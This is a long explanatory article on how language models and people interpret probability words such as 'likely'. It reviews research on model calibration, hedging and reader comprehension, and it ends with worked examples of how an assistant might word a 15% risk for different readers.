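Suppose a model writes "likely" in 200 answers and 140 of them (70%) are right. When asked for a number, the model gives 80% as the meaning of "likely", while readers take it to mean 65%. The readers' interpretation is 15 points below the model's stated meaning but only 5 points below the hit rate. Replacing "likely" with "80%" would make their estimates less accurate, moving them from 5 points too low to 10 points too high.

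The hit rate measures calibration, which is usually separate from whether a reader understood the message. The two are easy to confuse here because nobody can be sure what probability the model's word represents. Sherman Kent could tell the State Department that he had meant odds of 65 to 35. A model will also produce a number if asked, but that number may be unrelated to how the model generated the word.

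### Asking for a number

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 words, ten times per word. The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people.

On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. People disagree about "possible" more than about most other words, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer compilation of human answers that puts "possible" at 46%, which would remove most of the gap.

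The models also gave higher numbers than people for most of the other words. Adding the numbers for pairs of opposites shows how much higher. If "likely" means 80%, "unlikely" ought to mean 20%, for a total of 100%, but people's totals are usually lower.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average difference per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
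| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

A five-point difference is small compared with the variation among readers of American intelligence reports, whose estimates had standard deviations of about 13 to 21 points.

Whether the models' numbers are too high depends on which people they are compared with. The average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" in the intelligence experiment add up to 102, and the medians in the Illinois study of climate reports add up to 100. The models' total of 95.7 looks slightly low next to those totals. This comparison isn't perfect either, because those readers saw the words in sentences and some had an official scale to consult. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is old and that people's use of the words may have changed.

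The models rated both positive and negative words higher than people do, but the paper's abstract describes a "systematic upward bias" only for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable". The extra bias for negative words averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was on the edge of statistical significance (p = .05 on one test and .067 on another). It was not significant when the researchers also asked for an explanation. The body of the paper more accurately calls it "suggestive rather than established".

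Asking for explanations generally made each model's answers less variable but increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange failures. GPT-5.4 nano put "impossible" near zero on some attempts, at 50% on others and at 90% on at least one. GPT-OSS-20B once put "almost certain" at 1%. Its explanation shows that it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt, including the quotation marks.

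### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model agreed with itself. They gave the model a number, such as 70, and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. Then, in a separate query, they gave it the phrase and asked for a number. If the model answered "likely" and later put "likely" at 75, the error was 5 points:

round-trip error = | number given − number recovered |

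Each model made 150 of these round trips. A model that always recovered 50 would have an average error of 25 points, so a useful model must have a lower error than that.

Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few numbers has to round. If it uses *k* evenly spaced numbers, each covers a band 100/*k* points wide, and the average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width:

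smallest possible average error = 25 / *k*

With ten numbers, that is 2.5 points.

| Model | Different numbers used | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
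| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The other eight models had errors between 4.6 and 12.8 points. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-5's error was 4.6 points, for example, compared with 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano.

The four lowest-ranked models did worse than one that always recovers 50, but they weren't necessarily all guessing. A model can respond to the number it receives and still do worse than a constant 50 if some of its answers are at the wrong end of the scale. To check for guessing, the researchers shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled answers did as well as the real ones. Only Mistral-7B was clearly indistinguishable from chance, and Llama3-8B was borderline. The paper's discussion section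 says models at chance level came from "both proprietary and open-weight families", but these two are both open-weight, and GPT-5.4 nano passed the test easily.

Word choice was another source of inconsistency. When given the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same phrase, while Gemma4 8B used about three different ones.

A good round-trip score shows that one copy of a model could pass a probability to another in words without losing much, but not that a person would understand the same probability from those words. A model that swapped "likely" and "unlikely" both when turning numbers into words and when turning words back into numbers would get a perfect score and mislead readers. The test also supplies the number, whereas a model answering a medical question has to produce its own, if it uses one at all.

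### Older models and other wordings

The research that Kejriwal described in *Fortune* tested models released by the end of 2023, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026) used 17 phrases and an earlier survey of 123 people. The researchers put each phrase into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked the model how probable the event was.

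GPT-4's answers differed reliably from people's for 12 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-3.5's for 11. (*When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the authors' institute, Ballon, gives 13 of 17 for the published version.) GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". The two medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

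Some answers changed when the researchers translated the prompts into Chinese. GPT-4's median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points. For "we doubt", GPT-4's median moved by 40 points and GPT-3.5's by 65. Translation may explain much of this, as it did when the climate panel's "likely" became *kěnéng*. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", which implies that the speaker thinks a claim is probably true.

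Kejriwal's article also reports that estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she". The 2024 version of the paper found no reliable difference between the two pronouns. Answers varied less with either pronoun than without one, but the sentences with pronouns were all about habits, such as waking up at 6 a.m., so the pronoun may not have been the cause.

Tang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to choose a probability word based on evidence. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked whether the next would "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" be below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance on such questions, but it tended to keep the same word as the probability rose. One of the paper's measures counted this as consistency, even though GPT-4 was failing to respond to the evidence.

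### When the model knows the answer

How a model interprets someone else's "likely" can depend on whether the statement is true. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Neither the people nor the models could know about the boss's pets, so they had to base their answers on the word "likely".

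Seven of the ten models agreed with the most common human answers significantly more closely than individual people did, largely because people's answers vary so much. GPT-4 and Gemini did especially well.

The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. A sentence might say that someone believes it is likely that the capital of Peru is Lima. Whether the person is correct should not affect the reading of "likely", because the question is what that person thinks. But the six best models gave numbers that averaged 7 points lower for false statements. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed the same tendency, but much more weakly.

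This matters when an assistant summarises other people's work. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two short passages about imaginary studies, both of which called their finding "probable". In ChatGPT's headline on human-caused climate change, scientists "conclude", while in its headline on vaccines and autism, a study "suggests" a "possible link". Both headlines would mislead someone who wants to know how sure the scientists in the passages were, though many readers would prefer them because the first claim is true and the second is false.

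### How often answers marked "likely" are right

A model's hit rate for a word, meaning how often its answers with that word are right, is easy to calculate from questions with known answers. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) calculates this rate for seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of questions about subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. The researchers told each model to add one expression of confidence to its answer.

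Within one set of questions, the hit rates were fairly stable. Rates from one batch predicted those in another batch from the same set with an average error of about 8 percentage points. When the researchers applied the rates to a different set, the error rose to about 18 points. The order of the expressions also changed, with an average rank correlation between sets of only 0.21 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

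The hit rates mostly fell as the questions got harder. When a model did better on a subject, its answers marked "likely" were also right more often. A user who learns from a hundred easy questions that a chatbot's "fairly certain" answers are nearly always right will therefore trust them too much on hard questions.

Asking models for a percentage was not clearly better. Their percentages were off by about 17 points on average, twice the error for words within a single set and about the same as the error for words across sets. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 80 models, found that the uncertainty models expressed in words was better calibrated than the numbers they stated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

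### Fitting a number to each word

Duan and colleagues proposed a method called VOCAL that works out the numbers from a model's record. It starts with answers in which the model has used phrases such as "I think" or "almost certain", and with a note of whether each answer was right. Every phrase gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1. An answer's confidence, *c*, is the average of the numbers for the phrases in it. The method then looks for the numbers that make the average loss as small as possible:

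loss for a right answer = −log *c*

loss for a wrong answer = −log (1 − *c*)

The penalty is large for a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence. If "likely" appeared on its own in 100 answers and 70 were right, the best number for it would be 0.70, its hit rate. When answers contain several phrases, the calculation is less direct because the method can raise one phrase's number and lower another's to get the same average.

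Many phrases are too rare to give a reliable number, so VOCAL adds a penalty when similar phrases have different numbers:

penalty = γ × sum over all pairs of [similarity × (difference between their numbers)²]

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is sensible, but the measure of similarity is odd. It counts the three-part sequences that two phrases share, presumably sequences of letters, since most of the phrases are shorter than three words. By that measure "likely" and "unlikely" are similar, with four of their six sequences in common, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty is light, but it matters most for the rare phrases it is supposed to help.

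Duan and colleagues fitted the numbers on 300 questions from each set and tested them on others. Their main measure was the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With numbers taken from studies of people, GPT-4o scored only 0.41 on school mathematics, so its wrong answers tended to sound more confident than its right ones. VOCAL raised this to about 0.6. In six comparisons with methods that use the model's internal probabilities for a single answer, VOCAL scored between 0.57 and 0.72 and did better in five. It was often about as good as methods that generate several answers and compare them, which take more computation.

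These scores are moderate, but they come from questions the method had not seen, so the words carry some information about whether an answer is right. The numbers for individual phrases are much harder to believe.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5, science questions | GPT-3.5, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 92% | 68% | 88% | – |
| very likely | 85% | 36% | – | – |
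| likely | 66% | 0% | – | 99.7% |
| I think | 63% | 71% | 72% | 91% |
| not completely confident | – | – | 76% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues treat the gap between the "people" and GPT-4o columns as evidence that models and humans mean different things by these words. A simpler explanation is that the method had very few examples of each phrase. GPT-4o's 0% for "likely" implies that the word appeared almost only in wrong answers, and there may have been just one or two. "Very likely" has exactly the same value as seven other phrases in the full GPT-4o list, including "because", which doesn't express uncertainty.

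The medical questions come from licensing exams, which often ask for the "most likely" cause of a patient's symptoms, so a model that uses "most likely" in its answer may only be repeating the question. VOCAL gave that phrase 100% for GPT-3.5.

### Whether the word follows the model's own doubts

A low hit rate doesn't prove that a model chose the wrong word. A person who is sincerely sure of a wrong answer conveys what they think by calling it "almost certain". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore compared a model's words with how consistently it answered, rather than with whether it was correct.

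The researchers had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the original one. If eight out of ten did not contradict it, they put the model's confidence at 80%. They then averaged the confidence over all the sentences with a given word to get that word's number. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

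| Model | Average error, same question set | Average error, different set | Rank correlation of words between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 12 points | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.46 |

Much as with hit rates, the number a word stood for was fairly consistent within one set of questions and less so in another, especially for GPT-5.

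Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors are less impressive than they look, because its consistency hardly varied with the word it used. If a model's answers are about 90% consistent whether it writes "possibly", "probably" or neither, the figure for each word will apply well to new questions, but readers will learn almost nothing from the words.

The high correlations for GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B suggest that the words at least kept their order, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the "words". When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the information was therefore in whether the model hedged at all. Readers of these models should pay more attention to the difference between "it is Lima" and "it is probably Lima" than to that between "probably" and "likely".

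GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most recent models in these studies, and newer ones may well do better. Larger models did better on the round trip, and in Liu and Cohan's study they used words more consistently across subjects. But they did not separate the words from one another any better.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

These tests measure different abilities, and a model could do perfectly on any one of them and still mislead its readers.

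| Test | A model that would pass | What its readers would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| its numbers for words match people's | one that knows what people mean by "likely" but attaches it to guesses that are usually wrong | they would trust the guesses |
| round trip from number to word and back | one that has "likely" and "unlikely" the wrong way round | they would take 80% for 20% |
| hit rate matches what readers hear | one that is right 70% of the time and adds "likely" to every answer | they could not tell good answers from bad |
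| fitted numbers separate right answers from wrong | one that writes "very likely" mainly when it is wrong | they would trust the worst answers most |
| words follow the model's consistency | one that gives the same wrong answer every time, without a hedge | they would believe it |

A programmer with VOCAL's table could use the model in the fourth row by flagging every "very likely" as doubtful. But a reader who sees only the phrase would still take it to mean about 85%.

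Models probably do best at matching people's numbers because text contains plenty of evidence about how people use "likely", but much less about how often a particular model is right about chemistry. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) found signs that models imitate how people use such phrases. In a popular training dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in the answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty in the questions. Models were 7% less accurate when Zhou added phrases of high certainty to prompts than when the added phrases expressed low certainty.

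A user who asks a chatbot what it meant by "likely" will probably get a sensible number, and a large model will give nearly the same number every time. That number is the word's stated meaning, but the user still won't know whether the model would answer the original question differently on a second try, or how often it is right about that subject when it uses the word.

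## How an assistant should choose a format and say what it means

Two of the largest developers of AI assistants publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and both cover uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the rule of thumb that an assistant should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The assistant should be more explicit when it is less sure and when a mistake could have worse consequences.

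The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking suits questions with a known answer, such as the capital of Peru, but helps little with forecasts. Suppose an assistant gives a patient a 15% chance of returning to hospital, and the patient does return. That does not make the 15% a "hedged wrong answer", because about 15 in 100 such patients do return.

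An assistant that has arrived at 15% still has to choose between "15%", "unlikely" and "17 to 3 against". The rule of thumb covers only whether to mention the uncertainty, so the Model Spec's advice on clarifying questions is more useful here. It tells the assistant to weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", it should ask which team, unless it already knows which one the user supports.

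This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes describe the Model Spec as outlining "intended model behavior", so it is evidence of how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, not of how it does behave.

The other document is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic says holds its model Claude to high standards of honesty. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi lists "calibrated" among those standards. Calibration would make Claude's 15% a good estimate, but a reader could still misunderstand it.

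### How users react to an assistant's uncertainty

Warren and colleagues followed their eight interviews with a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% of whom thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question. But asking the chatbot how confident it was came near the bottom of the list of ways they checked its answers, so an assistant can't rely on people to ask.

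The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who each viewed a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a percentage (85% or 30%), a label, a speech bubble or a phrase in the answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62.

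That difference is tiny. Anyone who took the percentages as the chance of a right answer should have thought much less of an answer marked 30% than of one marked 85%. The averages combine all four formats, but the researchers found no sign that the gap was larger for percentages. Many participants presumably ignored the indicator or thought it measured something else, as some interviewees had.

People trusted an answer slightly less when it came with a percentage than with a "high" or "low" confidence label. This isn't a good reason to avoid percentages, since the wrong answers deserved less trust. The differences between formats disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell furthest when the chatbot had been confident and wrong.

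More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

| How the uncertainty appeared | Agreed with the AI | Gave the right answer |
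|---|---|---|
| not at all | 67% | 66% |
| one score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| a score for each step of the reasoning | 67% | 65% |
| shading on individual words | 73% | 65% |

Only the rise in agreement with shaded words was statistically significant. People agreed more often both when the AI was right (89%, compared with 83% without shading) and when it was wrong (57%, compared with 52%), so the shading did not help them answer correctly.

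Scores for each step had a different drawback, because they led people to check answers less often. People clicked a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. (The paper elsewhere gives the link figures for this group as 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. Those can't average 32%, so the size of the drop is uncertain.) Participants may have treated the display as a substitute for checking, much like the interviewee who assumed that a confident chatbot had already checked its answer.

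The comparison tests more than format, because the scores came from different sources. The researchers asked the model for the overall score and the step scores, but based the shading on the probability of each word. A model can split probability between "often" and "usually" while still assigning a high probability to the fact itself, so the shaded words may not be the ones worth checking.

Small changes in phrasing can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

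A more promising idea is to tell people why something is doubtful and what they can do about it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that picks out the uncertain passages in a long answer, explains the concern and suggests how to respond. Their 18 participants checked answers more efficiently with it than with plain confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. The study is small, but several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for this kind of explanation.

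The two larger experiments measured trust, agreement and checking, all of which can change for reasons other than understanding. Neither included a question about what probability people took from the answer.

### Training a model to hedge

Whatever format an assistant uses, it first needs an estimate worth reporting. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to choose words that match how consistently they answer. For each training question, the researchers:

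1. collected ten answers from the model
2. counted, for each answer, how many of the other nine did not contradict it
3. looked up that share in a table of probability words
4. rewrote the answer to include the word
5. trained the model on the rewritten answers.

If six of the other nine answers were compatible with "Lima", for example, the share would be 67% and the rewritten answer would call Lima "likely". Scoring works in a similar way:

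faithfulness = 1 − | probability the wording conveys − share of answers that do not contradict it |

The researchers averaged this over ten bands of consistency, from 0–10% to 90–100%. A model that always sounds certain scores well in the top bands and badly in the bottom ones, so it averages about 0.5 out of a possible 1.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to express uncertainty | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
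| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Telling the models to express uncertainty helped only a little, but training them to do it helped a lot. The training took less than a day on one processor and lowered the largest model's accuracy by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points. However, all three models are small. A faithful hedge also reflects only the model's consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will learn to call it "certain".

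The method's weak point is its table of words. It uses "certain" for anything above 90% and "almost impossible" for 10–20%, which few readers would guess. The wording can also mislead. When the researchers asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, a trained model replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have been the director. Most people would think the model was ruling Elsley out, but he was its best guess. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm only about 25% sure" would avoid this misunderstanding. Eikema and colleagues report that their method also works with numbers, so developers who want faithful hedging don't have to use words.

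### When words are enough

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues for expressing probabilities in words, on the familiar grounds that a word suits vague knowledge and that a number can look too precise, especially when it comes from a machine. People who are bad with numbers may also misinterpret percentages.

Rounding addresses much of the concern about precision. The difficulty some people have with numbers is a stronger objection, but it doesn't show that they understand words any better. In the Leeds trial, patients overestimated the risk of side effects far more when they read "common" or "rare" than when they read percentages. For a reader who struggles with percentages, "15 out of 100 people" is worth trying before "unlikely".

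Words are fine when every plausible reading leads to the same decision. For example, "probably not" is enough for someone who asks whether to take an umbrella on a short walk.

More seriously, words make it easy to mislead people without quite lying. Thaler and colleagues showed 500 people the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had them describe it to 500 others who could not see it. When the first group had a reason to inform the second, because they earned more if the second group guessed accurately, only 14% preferred words to numbers.

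Other senders earned more if the receiver guessed high, or if they guessed low, and these senders used words much more often. Most were reluctant to lie with numbers. About three quarters of those who wanted a high guess reported a figure no more than 3 points above the truth. Those who chose words were less scrupulous, and senders were more likely to choose words when the true figure was bad for them. Saying "66%" when the real chance is 57% is a lie, but saying "probable" is defensible even if the receiver takes it to mean 66%.

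The receivers' guesses were 22.7 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Even receivers who knew what the sender wanted did not adjust for it enough.

Unlike the people in the experiment, an assistant isn't paid for each red ball, but a company that uses one to sell insurance may want customers to worry, and users often want good news. The experiment tested only people, so it doesn't show that models behave the same way. A sensible precaution is to choose the format before considering whether the number is welcome. If an assistant writes "a 70% chance of success" for one business plan, it should write "a 30% chance of success" for a weaker one, not "success is certainly possible".

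### Ranges

A range such as "10–20%" seems a good compromise because it expresses uncertainty without the vagueness of a word. It also carries information that a single figure lacks. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, give the example of a model that rates two teams as equally likely to win. Its estimate would be 50% whether it had good evidence that the teams were evenly matched or no information about either. The researchers instead prompt the model for the lowest plausible and highest defensible probabilities, which might be 45–55% for well-known teams and 10–90% for unknown ones.

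Readers can probably understand such ranges, because participants in Mandel and Irwin's experiment understood NATO's ranges as well without words as with them. But each of those ranges defined a word, so the experiment doesn't show whether people understand a range around a single forecast. A reader might think that 10–90% means the event itself will vary.

Ranges can also mislead. Thaler and colleagues let some senders choose between an exact number and a range 10 percentage points wide, and an incentive to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. Because the ends of each range had to be multiples of five, a sender could describe a 57% chance as either "50–60%" or "55–65%". Both are true, but their midpoints are five points apart.

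Giving the central estimate along with the range prevents this. An assistant could write "about 15%, but with so little information I could defend anything from 5% to 30%". This is also safer than "15%, with low confidence", since Irwin and Mandel found that readers change the estimate itself when they are told confidence is low. In most conversations, a rounded figure is enough, and a range is worth adding only if its width might change what the user does.

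### Adding a word to a number

Readers of intelligence reports did better with a word and a number than with the word alone, but readers of the cancer-drug information did worse with a word and a number than with the number alone. Both results support including the number, and neither supports adding a word to it.

A simple calculation shows why "common" does more harm than "likely". Suppose that readers give the number nine tenths of the weight and the word one tenth:

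received probability = 0.9 × number + 0.1 × usual reading of the word

| Word and number | Usual reading of the word | Received probability |
|---|---|---|
| likely, 75% | 73% | 74.8% |
| unlikely, 15% | 29% | 16.4% |
| very common, 15% | 60% | 19.5% |
| common, 5% | 59% | 10.4% |

Nobody has measured the one tenth, and real readers will differ, but the pattern fits the experiments. Adding "likely" to 75% hardly changes a reader's estimate, while adding "common" to 5% doubles it. An assistant should leave the word out unless the reader needs it, for example because an official report requires it. If the assistant includes the word, it should put the number first, because that order removed the distortion in the European Food Safety Authority's test of "unlikely".

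### Choosing a format

An assistant can settle most cases by working through a few questions. The answers rest partly on experiments and partly on judgment.

| Question | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is the figure the assistant's own? | If so, settle on a number before choosing any words. If not, keep the source's term and add its range and the name of its scale. | Experiments show that ranges in the sentence help. Settling on the number first is judgment. |
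| What is it a probability of? | Name the event, the period and the reference class. | Surveys show that people get these wrong. Evidence that explaining them helps is weaker. |
| Which convention has the reader used? | Answer in the same one, if it is clear. | Mostly judgment, though experienced bettors do read odds well. |
| Will different kinds of reader see it? | Use a percentage, without odds or an undefined word. | Official scales disagree. Choosing percentages over frequencies is judgment. |
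| Could a misreading still do damage? | Add a second format, or ask. | Judgment, helped by some arithmetic. |

An assistant that relays someone else's probability should keep its own estimate separate. It might write, "The report calls an attack 'likely', which NATO's 2016 scale defines as 60–90%. My own estimate is 50%." This is difficult for models because their interpretation of another person's "likely" can shift depending on whether they rate the claim as true. If the source doesn't define its terms, the assistant should quote the word and say that it is undefined, because supplying a number would mean guessing what the writer meant.

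A reader's question is the best guide to the convention they use. Someone who writes "+150" can read American odds, and someone who mentions Intelligence Community Directive 203 knows the American intelligence scale for expressing probability. A job title or a country is weaker evidence, since a nurse may be asking about a horse race.

An assistant that matches the reader's convention can also copy a bad one, such as giving a relative reduction in risk without the underlying risks. If a user asks how much a drug "cuts the risk", the assistant can answer "by half, from 2% to 1%", which gives the relative figure the user expects and the two risks needed to interpret it.

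### When to ask

The choice between one format, two formats and a question depends on what each is likely to cost:

cost of one format = chance of misreading × cost of a misreading

cost of two formats = cost of one format × share of misreadings that remain + cost of the extra words

cost of asking = time and annoyance of a question

Asking is worthwhile only if its drawbacks are smaller than those of both alternatives. The formulas assume that the user's reply clears up all confusion, which makes asking look better than it is. Suppose, for example, that one reader in ten would misread a single format, a question takes a minute, and a second format takes three seconds to read.

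| Situation | One format | Two formats | Asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a misreading wastes 12 seconds, and a second format prevents nine in ten | 0.02 min | 0.05 min | 1 min | one format |
| a misreading wastes an hour, and a second format prevents nine in ten | 6 min | 0.65 min | 1 min | two formats |
| a misreading wastes an hour, and a second format prevents half | 6 min | 3.05 min | 1 min | asking |

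These numbers are made up, and an assistant could not know them exactly. But giving a probability in a second format takes so little effort that an assistant needs a special reason to ask the reader a question instead, usually that it doesn't know the intended probability itself.

When an assistant states its own estimate, it knows the number and can write it in any format. When a user passes on someone else's number, the assistant may not know what it means. Suppose a user writes, "My lawyer puts our chances at 4 to 1. Should I settle?" The lawyer may have meant an 80% chance of winning or a 20% chance. The assistant needs to know which before it can convert the odds into a percentage, and its advice might be the opposite in the two cases.

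When it's unclear which way the odds run, the assistant can sometimes answer both ways, as in "80% if those are odds of winning, 20% if they are odds against". This is better than asking if the rest of the answer is short. If the answer would be long, or if the assistant is about to act on the number by placing a bet or sending an email, it should ask first. If it is working unattended and has nobody to ask, it should state its assumption where people will see it and put off anything it can't undo.

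An assistant's question should also be about what was meant. For example, asking "Did your lawyer mean four chances of winning for every one of losing?" can prevent a mistake. Asking whether the user prefers odds or percentages may not, because people can prefer a format that misleads them, as many did in the statin experiment.

### A 15% chance for four readers

Suppose the assistant estimates, from the records of similar patients, that the prime minister who has just had heart surgery has a 15% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. If it expressed this chance only in words, the right word would depend on whose table of probability terms it used.

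| Scale | Term for 15% |
|---|---|
| American intelligence | very unlikely |
| British intelligence | highly unlikely |
| NATO | unlikely |
| climate panel | unlikely |
| European medicine leaflets | very common |
| training table used by Eikema and colleagues | almost impossible |

The leaflet scale is for side effects and the training table is for a model's own answers, so nobody should use either for this forecast. But a reader who knows one of them may still have it in mind.

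**The patient.** The prime minister asks whether he will have to go back. The assistant could write:

> Out of 100 people your age who have this operation, about 15 are back in hospital within 30 days and about 85 are not. These figures come from hospital records and don't account for how well you are recovering.

The count makes clear that 15% is a share of patients, not of his days or symptoms. "About 1 in 7" would be shorter, but it could make the risk seem larger. If he asks about another risk, the assistant should give that out of 100 too. Mentioning the 85 as well is partly a judgment call, though giving both the chance of rain and the chance of no rain was among the more promising ways to explain rain forecasts.

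**The analyst.** An American intelligence analyst wants a sentence for a report that follows the directive:

> There is about a 15% chance that the prime minister will return to hospital within 30 days of his operation, which is "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale (5–20%). This estimate is based on the records of similar patients because we have no information about his recovery.

The assistant includes the term because the analyst's agency uses it, not because it makes the number clearer. Naming the scale helps readers see that 5–20% defines the term and isn't a margin of error for this patient. The basis of the estimate is in a separate sentence so readers are less likely to confuse it with the probability. For a British analyst, the assistant would change the term to "highly unlikely" and the range to 10–20%. If it didn't know which scale the agency used, it would leave the term out.

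**The bettor.** A bettor has found a bookmaker offering 6.00 on the prime minister's return to hospital and asks whether to take it:

> I put the chance at about 15%. A price of 6.00 breaks even at 16.7%, so if I'm right, you would lose an average of about 10p for every £1 you bet.

The bettor used a decimal price, so the assistant doesn't need to add fractional or American odds. It does need to give its own probability separately from the one implied by the price, because whether the bet is worth making depends on the difference. A 15% chance of getting back £6 is worth 90p, so a £1 bet loses 10p on average. That loss could disappear if the estimate is a little too low, so the assistant could reasonably add that the bet would be slightly profitable at 17%.

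**The shared document.** The prime minister's office wants a line for a briefing that doctors, officials and foreign diplomats will read, some of them in translation:

> The prime minister has about a 15% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days of his operation, and about an 85% chance of not returning in that time. This estimate comes from the records of similar patients.

The statement leaves out probability words because readers have learned different scales for them and a translator might change their meaning. It also leaves out odds because some readers would not know which way round to read them. A whole number avoids confusion between decimal points and commas. Asking each reader which format they prefer would be impractical, and the second percentage already makes the direction clear. If the office later wants a headline, "15%" will still fit, since it is shorter than "unlikely".

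## How to measure misunderstanding across fields

Most experiments on how people read probabilities have the same basic design. The researcher picks a probability, gives a reader a message that expresses it, asks what probability the message conveys, and compares the reader's answer with the intended one. To test an assistant, the researcher has to give it a probability and have it write an answer that expresses that number, because a model's own "likely" has no known intended probability.

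Asking "What chance did the assistant mean?" tests understanding, while answers to "What do you think the chance is?" also reflect any distrust of the assistant. A study that asks both can separate the two. Asking people whether they understood is no substitute for testing them. In a study of American Medication Guides, leaflets for certain prescription drugs, Yang and colleagues report that 449 patients scored an average of 52.7% on comprehension. Yet in a national survey of 3,852 people who had received such a guide, 87% rated understanding it as "about average" to "very easy".

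### Two ways to score a range

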